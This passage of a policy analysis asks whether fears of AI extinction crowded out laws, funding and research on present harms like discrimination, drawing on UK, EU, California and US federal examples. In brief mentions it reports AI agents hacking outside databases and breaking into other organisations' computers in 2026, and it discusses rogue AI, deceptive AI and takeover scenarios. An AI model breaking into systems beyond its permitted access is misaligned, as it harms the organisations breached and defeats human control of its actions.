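The count can still put a rough limit on how many detailed documents on discrimination were displaced by concern about AI pursuing its own goals. Only ten documents in six years cover that concern in detail. If each had taken the place of one on discrimination, there would otherwise have been 47 detailed documents on discrimination instead of 37. That difference is noticeable, but it assumes the worst case. The limit would be higher if we also counted documents on dangerous capabilities and weapons, as many critics would.

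### Which risks experts put first

Whether 123 documents on dangerous capabilities is too many depends on how serious the danger is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

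Each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. For discrimination, one expert gave 70 points to "substantial" harm, 30 to "severe" harm, and none to catastrophic harm.

If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts on average saw a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, 21% from cyberattacks and weapons, and 18% from concentration of power. They then assumed a pragmatic effort to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10%:

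- dangerous capabilities, 12%
- cyberattacks and weapons, 12%
- environmental harm, 12%
- inequality and unemployment, 11%
- concentration of power, 11%

Each of the last three gets good coverage in at most ten of the 684 federal documents. On this evidence, lawmakers have neglected some of the harms that critics of extinction talk care about most. But they haven't focused on rogue AI instead, which also gets good coverage in only ten documents. The experts gave rogue AI a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions.

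These estimates are probably too high, because the experts rated only risks in their own fields, people who answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than good forecasters do. The threshold for a catastrophe also covers very different harms, from a fraud epidemic that cost $100 billion to a pandemic that killed 100 million people. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

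The scale also underrates discrimination, which can do great harm without killing a million people or costing $100 billion. A government that divided its budget according to the rankings would be deciding, perhaps without noticing, that many moderate injustices matter less than a small chance of disaster.

### Britain's institute drops bias

We also can't tell from a count who wanted a rule or what they gave up to get it. That requires looking at particular decisions. Britain's are a good place to start because its government did so much to put extinction on the diplomatic agenda. Around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, it set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models.

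Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the government had gone too far. It said concerns about existential risk were exaggerated and "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". The committee thought it almost certain that no such risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten.

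The committee wanted faster action on cybersecurity, child abuse images and discrimination, which resembles the critics' case, but it also wanted Britain to make money from AI. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, the committee warned that an over-cautious country could miss an AI "goldrush". The report cites a lawyer and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, for the view that existential risk was distracting from more immediate risks. Investors can use this claim to oppose costly rules on frontier models without supporting any rules on discrimination.

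The committee still wanted the government to take disasters seriously. It recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and it asked the institute to work out how AI could cause a catastrophe and what the warning signs would be. The committee's ten-year forecast has held up poorly. Stuart Russell had told the committee that language models couldn't make and carry out long-term plans. That claim is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have hacked into outside databases, as they did in the summer of 2026.

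In February 2025, a year after the committee's report, the government went against part of what the committee had recommended. The committee had asked the institute to develop ways to identify and reduce harms to society, and an official had said that the institute would examine such harms. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government said that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start.

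Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The last two are present harms, and Kyle's examples didn't include loss of control. The new focus keeps crime and national security but drops discrimination, so a split between present and long-run risks doesn't describe it well.

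Critics objected at once. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society. The agency's decision is the clearest case in Britain of officials paying less attention to a present harm, bias, while still focusing on a possible catastrophe, an AI-assisted pathogen.

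It is less clear that fear of catastrophe prompted the change. Kyle presented it as a way of "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy", and Computer Weekly reported that he would announce it alongside a partnership with Anthropic. That same week the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. A British government that wanted good relations with Washington had a reason to drop the word "bias", whatever its view of catastrophic risk.

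The institute would probably not have existed without the fear of frontier AI, so the promise that people affected by biased software lost had come from that fear. Their complaint would be stronger if ministers had funded the institute with money taken from the equality regulator, but nothing in Kyle's announcement suggests that they did.

The Lords heard evidence that a data protection bill would weaken people's rights to contest decisions made by AI. The government had introduced the first version of the bill in July 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, to cut burdens on business. The policy predates the concern about extinction, so that concern can't explain it.

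### California's two kinds of bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to have a written safety plan and a way to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophes such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Groups worried about existential risk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

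One opponent, the Silicon Valley congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, wrote that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed it that September, made the related objection that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for important decisions or with sensitive data. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

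AB 2930, which would have required companies to test automated tools used in important decisions for discrimination, had failed a month earlier. Its author withdrew it on the last night of the session, after amendments had narrowed it to employment. SB 1047 was before the same legislature and may have used up time and goodwill that AB 2930 needed. But business groups had lobbied hard against AB 2930, which would be enough to explain its failure.

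The next year is a better test because the two kinds of bill had different outcomes. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which unions had backed. It would have required employers to tell workers when software helped make decisions about them, and barred them from relying on software alone to fire or discipline anyone.

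Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses future catastrophes, and vetoed SB 7, which was meant to protect workers. The number of businesses that would have had to pay is a simpler explanation for the two decisions than whether the harm was present or future. SB 53 applies to a few rich companies and mostly requires them to document things, and Anthropic had endorsed it. SB 7 would have applied to employers across the state, and Newsom objected that its notices would burden businesses that used even harmless tools.

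SB 1047 also fits this explanation. It concerned future disasters and exposed companies to lawsuits, and it failed. Other laws about present harms passed in the same years, including the 2024 bills on deepfakes and SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025. SB 243 requires the makers of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's civil rights regulator also issued rules, in force since 1 October 2025, that explain how discrimination law applies to hiring software. Workers therefore gained some protection within days of SB 53, though less than SB 7 would have given them.

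### The European Union postpones its rules on hiring tools

The European Union (EU) was already working on a law about present harms before ChatGPT existed. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act that sorted systems by what people use them for. Its "high-risk" category included software for hiring, credit and policing. Suppliers of these systems would have to check their data for bias, keep records and make sure a person could oversee the system.

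ChatGPT appeared while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. They kept the rules for hiring software, so at this stage concern about advanced AI had not weakened the law's protections for job applicants. However, the late argument over general-purpose models did take up much of the final negotiations.

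The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, such as machinery. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool must therefore wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

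The EU began policing frontier models and delayed its rules on discrimination, which is the sequence critics fear. However, the companies that wanted a delay had asked for it to cover both sets of duties. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause, but the Commission let the duties on general-purpose models begin on time.

The Commission said it postponed only the high-risk duties because the technical standards were late. A supplier of hiring software, for example, needs to know what counts as an adequate check for bias, and the standards bodies hadn't finished deciding. Independent experts had already written a code of practice for general-purpose models by July 2025. The code applies to a few dozen developers at most, many of them American, while the high-risk duties would affect thousands of European firms. The Commission had also made cutting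 red tape a central aim after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind.

Standards for hiring software could still be late partly because officials and experts who could have worked on them spent 2025 on the code for frontier models instead. This is hard to test without knowing who worked on what. Private standards bodies did most of the work on standards, while the Commission's AI Office ran the process for the code, which suggests that the overlap was small.

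The Omnibus also addressed a present harm by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added this ban while rushing to cut costs for business, perhaps because few reputable companies sell such systems.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Most new AI law in the United States comes from the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the CCIA also estimated, based on its own assumptions, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the CCIA's economist expects from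 faster AI adoption.

The federal government has tried several times to override, or preempt, these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

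Colorado shows how this pressure can affect people now. Its 2024 AI Act was the broadest state law against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and housing. In his order, Trump singled out the Act and claimed that it might force AI models to give false answers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department backed lawsuits over the Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements.

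Colorado is the clearest of these cases of people losing a protection against a present harm. The stated motives for weakening the Act were cost, national leadership in AI and hostility to anti-discrimination rules, and there is no sign that anyone did it to focus on extinction. Industry doesn't always win, though. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the CCIA had asked him to veto it.

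In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft bill that made a more direct trade between the two kinds of risk. It would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year. In return, states would have had to suspend their laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates objected.

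Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also criticized the draft, saying it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Even if the draft sacrificed consumers' interests for the sake of frontier safety, the group didn't think it did much for frontier safety.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above a compute threshold. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for businesses that use AI. A state could therefore still regulate an employer's use of a hiring tool, but might be unable to pass a stricter version of California's SB 53. The bill would mainly restrict state laws about long-run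 risks.

It is unclear whether "developers" means only the companies that the bill covers. If it does, the small firm that sells the hiring tool is unaffected. If courts read it to include anyone who builds AI, states could lose the power to make that firm disclose or audit its product's bias. Trahan later offered a way around this problem in an outline published on 19 November, which would make federal law a minimum and let states keep more protective laws.

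The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on "super intelligence" that cannot be enforced in court. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

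The accord is voluntary and took up no time in Congress, so it hasn't directly displaced any law. It could do so indirectly if legislators decided that the companies had dealt with the problem. But the accord doesn't claim to deal with discrimination or fraud, so the case for binding rules on frontier models would weaken first, which gives people who fear extinction good reason to be unhappy with it.

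Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, with new audit and disclosure rules for AI that helps build better AI. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, and they have promised to investigate AI safety incidents and government surveillance.

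Those investigations will have to compete with many others. Lau and colleagues' account of November gives the most space to the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, which had set off hearings and several bills. If the main constraint is time in Congress, a legislator who wants a vote on discrimination by AI may lose more of that time to export controls than to debates about extinction.

Some state officials would divide the work between the states and the federal government, so long-term risks and present harms would compete less for lawmakers' attention. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State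 Authority in National AI Framework* describes a similar proposal that governors of both parties made in November. Utah's legislature could then work on deepfakes without taking time from a debate in Congress about loss of control. Fiefia's own plans do not fit this division neatly, since he intends to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents to the state.

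## Money, researchers and company interests

Somebody has usually paid for the research behind an AI law, and sometimes for the advisers who explained it to legislators, before the legislature votes. If fear of extinction drew money and researchers away from work on present harms, the effect might not show up in a count of bills for years.

### What donors spend

Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, lists 13 of the main donors to AI safety in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its estimates of their funding add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

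Nobody seems to keep a similar list for work on present harms, but some of the large commitments are public. Humanity AI (2026), a group of ten American foundations including Ford and MacArthur, plans to spend $500 million over five years, focusing on jobs, education and culture. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed an initial $250 million to help workers and economies cope with AI, according to Shafaqna's *Assisting workers during AI era* (2026). The Omidyar Network, set up by the founder of eBay, has put together a $30 million portfolio on generative AI, according to the Associated Press' *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder’s philanthropy* (2026).

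| Funder | Main purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's 13 funders, 2025 | AI safety | About $570 million |
| Manifund's 13 funders, 2026 | AI safety and some other catastrophic risks | About $1.85 billion expected |
| Humanity AI | AI's effects on jobs, education and culture | $500 million over five years |
| OpenAI Foundation | Workers and economies disrupted by AI | $250 million to begin with |
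| Omidyar Network | Generative AI in the public interest | $30 million over several years |

Humanity AI's funding comes to $100 million a year, and the AI safety funders expect to spend about 18 times that in 2026. If the OpenAI Foundation spent its $250 million on workers within a year, adding that to Humanity AI's funding would lower the ratio to about five to one.

Both ratios are rough. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and Manifund warns that it may have counted some money twice. Civil rights groups and unions can pay for work on biased software out of their general budgets, which no list of AI grants would include.

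Public money is even harder to divide. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute £100 million in 2023. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law spends roughly $450 million a year. Nearly all its cases have nothing to do with AI, but it would also handle a complaint about a biased hiring tool, so comparing only budgets with "AI" in the title would leave out much of what governments spend on present harms.

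### Where the money would otherwise have gone

Even a large funding gap is displacement only if donors would otherwise have spent the money on present harms. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety and malaria. In October 2026 it said that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will by default donate its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder on Manifund's list, also gives to animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, held separate grant rounds this year for climate change and animal welfare.

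If these donors lost interest in AI safety, they would probably spend more on their other causes. Children in countries with malaria may therefore have lost more from Moskovitz's interest in AI than job applicants rejected by software did.

The foundations behind Humanity AI are mostly not the donors who fund AI safety, and they increased their spending on AI while safety funding was also growing. The Associated Press reports that Michele Jawando, who now runs the Omidyar Network, recruited foundations that had been less active on AI, such as Doris Duke and Lumina. They might have given even more if there had been less talk of extinction, but that talk could just as easily have drawn their attention to AI.

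The OpenAI Foundation differs in paying for both kinds of work from one budget. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes its promise to grant $1 billion within a year for health research and for softening AI's effects on jobs and mental health, especially children's. Its "AI resilience" programme covers model safety, biological threats and the safety of young users, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Spending more of the programme's money on model safety leaves less for protecting teenagers from chatbots.

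But the foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, so both kinds of work can expect far more money than before. The source of the money is a more serious worry. The foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion, so a researcher who uses one of its grants to study job losses depends on the success of a company that may be causing them. Critics who distrust company money in AI safety have the same reason to distrust these grants.

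### Who does the research

Funding can also displace work by changing what people choose to study. Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and it automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A young computer scientist who would have been happy to audit hiring software might reasonably apply for that money instead.

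*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, is a critical account of how the AI safety field recruits people. It identifies four ways the field's ideas spread: online communities (including web forums and career advice), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Someone might read a forecast that puts advanced AI a few years away, get advice on a career in preventing disaster, and then enter a contest with a cash prize. This explains how a small group could build a field quickly. It doesn't show what the recruits would have done otherwise, and many might have taken ordinary software jobs.

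Conference papers give some idea of whether AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, shrank as AI safety grew. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences based on their titles and abstracts.

| Papers | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |
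| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 | 4.1 times |

Safety research grew very fast and overtook ethics research in 2025, but the share of conference papers on ethics also rose, from 4.6% to 6.0%. About 88% of the 2025 papers were on neither subject, so safety research could have drawn researchers from many fields other than ethics.

The critics' case is stronger for the seven general conferences on machine learning and language, where ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025 while safety reached 6.4%. These conferences matter a great deal for careers, so ethics researchers may have lost some standing there even as their field grew.

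Silva and Oduro are more interested in which harms safety research leaves out. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because they told the model to count most work on social bias in language models as ethics. They therefore also checked the words used in papers from every category. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only three describe racial harm as a safety issue, although some of the others found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English.

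The same count makes it hard to describe safety research as a study of the distant future. Of the safety papers, 72% cover how models work internally, how to find their weaknesses by attacking them, or how to train them to behave well. Only 28 papers deal with deceptive AI, methods of controlling it, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. There is probably more such work elsewhere, because researchers worried about existential risk have built many of their own institutions outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes.

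Co-authorship offers another way to look for competition between the fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and linked people who had written a paper together. By their measure, 83.1% of the links stayed within one group. Of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, 58% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, and they concluded that contact between the fields depends on very few people.

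The second result is much less striking than it sounds. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. About half the authors in the network also counted as mixed. The split is still real, since 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

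A split between AI ethics and AI safety doesn't show that one field took researchers from the other. If safety were drawing researchers away from ethics, we might expect many authors to have switched fields, which a researcher could check by following the same people from year to year. That check would miss students who choose safety before publishing anything, and career advice and prizes are most likely to influence those students.

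### Funded advisers in Washington

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of AI policy staff whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create. More than a dozen fellows worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

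Open Philanthropy had also funded think tanks that Congress consults. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million in two grants, and in 2023 RAND received over $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. That April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated a plan for the government to license advanced AI, and said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the plan wasn't final.

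Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared all this would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write a White House blueprint for AI rights, thought Congress would take up the subject once and then stop paying attention. If he was right, it mattered a lot who advised senators in 2023.

Horizon replied that it didn't select fellows for their belief in long-term risks or send them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy also denied screening for beliefs, although Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity. One senator's office said its fellow worked on biotechnology and had little to do with AI.

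An adviser whose salary comes from outside adds to an office's staff, so the office doesn't have to dismiss its expert on discrimination to take one. But the senator's time is limited, and a good adviser will influence how she spends it. The investigation shows that the fellows had access, but it doesn't identify a bill on present harms that anyone dropped because of them. Congress hasn't passed the licensing plan either. The fellows' influence may grow as they become more senior. All who have finished the fellowship have stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which encourages donors to support the programme.

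The investigation's most awkward finding for Open Philanthropy was its close ties to the companies Congress might regulate. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on the company's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz promised to put any profits from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Coefficient later decided to give its company shares to a malaria charity to keep AI policy funding independent of such investments, which partly addresses the conflict.

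### Millions for the midterms

By 2026 both sides were spending far more on elections than Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first fellows. They spent it through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation and has tried to block state AI rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Public First wants stricter rules. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the November elections.

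| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Donors include | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winning candidates | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York race of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

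Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, lost his primary. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from election filings that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

Public First's money came from people worried about advanced AI, and it helped elect Manny Rutinel, an architect of the Colorado law against discrimination by AI. If the distraction claim were right, the money should have promoted people who care about extinction at the expense of people who care about discrimination. Another of the group's winning candidates, Scott Wiener, fits that pattern better, since he wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. A third, Valerie Foushee, promised after the election to regulate chatbots.

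Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, while Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC. Neither group's spending looks large compared with the $445 million that Elon Musk put into the election. Leading the Future spends its money opposing binding rules, which threatens new protections for workers and consumers more directly than warnings of extinction do.

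### What a company might gain by warning about its own product

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and many people suspected the essay was a sales pitch.

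Critics had been making similar accusations since 2023, though they disagreed about the motive. Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*, for example, warns that rules meant to prevent doom would hand AI to a few "trustworthy" companies. It compares this to the aftermath of Facebook's privacy scandals, when many proposed reforms gave Facebook more control over people's data instead of giving users more control.

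If companies are issuing warnings for one of these reasons, it should affect what else they do.

| Alleged motive | What we would expect | Conduct that fits | Conduct that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid regulation | Warnings combined with resistance to binding rules | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and its president funded Leading the Future | Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Amodei funded Public First |
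| Attract investment | Louder warnings when a company needs money | Amodei's essay came as companies prepared share offerings | Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he had no AI company |
| Shut out rivals | Support for rules that small firms can't afford | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license advanced AI | Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing, and SB 53 covers only large developers |

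Much of the evidence that fits the first motive comes from OpenAI, and much of the evidence against it from Anthropic. In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. The lobbying is roughly what critics would predict, but Amodei's donation is the opposite, unless he expects the rules to hurt his rivals more.

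Leading the Future also counts against the idea that companies warn of doom to escape regulation. Its donors gave tens of millions of dollars to fight regulation openly, which suggests that they didn't expect such warnings to prevent it. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. Those employees had little to gain financially from stricter rules on their employer.

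A law's effect on competing AI companies depends more on its details than on the warnings that preceded it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman told Politico that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and leave start-ups alone. This is true of start-ups that stay small. But if an audit cost $5 million a year, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, while a newcomer that had just trained its first large model might have to give up. Raji objected that only a few companies would be able to comply with licensing, and the same could be true of any rule with high fixed costs.

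### Alexander's rebuttal

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks all these theories are plainly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence on independent experts includes the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents were mostly academics. He also points to people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Yann LeCun, by contrast, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, although we might expect him to issue warnings if they were good advertising.

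Alexander's history of Amodei is even more persuasive. In 2013 Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence, and a 62-page record of it survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. An adviser he hired that year suggested a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalls that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. *We Must Pace the Frontier* looks much less like a stock promotion given that Amodei was making a similar case nine years earlier.

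Some of this evidence is weaker than Alexander suggests. The AI Impacts survey had a low response rate. He says Geoffrey Hinton wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for a decade before he resigned and began warning the public. Alexander also has ties to the field, since he helps evaluate grant applications for Lightcone Commons, one of the AI safety funders on Manifund's list.

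The history also explains what Amodei believes better than it explains why he spoke up so forcefully in September 2026. One possible reason is the coming share offerings. Another is that AI agents had spent the summer breaking into other organisations' computers. The two were so close in time that we can't tell from the essay's date which mattered more.

### Sincere warnings that are good for business

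Critics can accept nearly everything Alexander says about sincerity and still object, because an honest warning can still help the company that gives it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan took a similar position in 2023, when he called fears about advanced AI "valid long-term concerns" but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

Markets could produce this result without anyone planning it. Among people who sincerely fear advanced AI, one might conclude that nobody should build it and become a campaigner. Another might conclude that careful people should build it before careless ones do, raise billions of dollars, and end up running an AI company. Warnings from chief executives will therefore tend to be compatible with building AI. The public hears much more from the executive than from the campaigner, even though neither has lied.

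The remedies that executives propose may be skewed in the same way. If all the leading companies slowed down equally, as Amodei's essay could be taken to recommend, each would spend less on the race and keep its place in it. In most industries, regulators would be suspicious of competitors who agreed to release new products more slowly. Such an agreement might still be a good idea if the danger is real, but someone other than the companies should set its terms.

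Critics who give this answer can no longer claim that the warnings are a trick. If the people issuing them are sincere and many independent researchers agree, regulators can't dismiss the danger by pointing to who profits. They can check whether a company accepts rules that go against its interests, and whether outsiders can verify its claims. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It let METR's researchers in, which few businesses would have done, but it redacted key evidence from their report.

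## Where work on present and long-run risks helps or obstructs the other

An inspector working inside an AI company, as METR's researchers did at Anthropic, could test for biased output as well as dangerous abilities. If many kinds of work overlap like this, people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction have less to argue about. But the arguments that the two kinds of work help each other apply to different harms, and the evidence is much stronger for some arguments than for others.

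### Small harms that add up

Most stories about AI and extinction have one decisive moment, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch almost everyone, and criminals break into household devices. Society survives all this until a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because so many people have stopped trusting what they hear. Countries are too busy with their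 own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic also supports the objection. The cyberattack in her story would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The earlier harms change the outcome only if a healthy society would survive the shock and a weakened one wouldn't.

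Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely this is, though she sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than a sudden takeover. The likelihood depends mostly on how strongly the harms reinforce one another. Suppose five things must all go wrong and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%. If any one of them makes the others almost certain, the chance is close to 50%. Kasirzadeh expects some reinforcement, as when citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, and she recommends computer simulations to study the strength of such effects.

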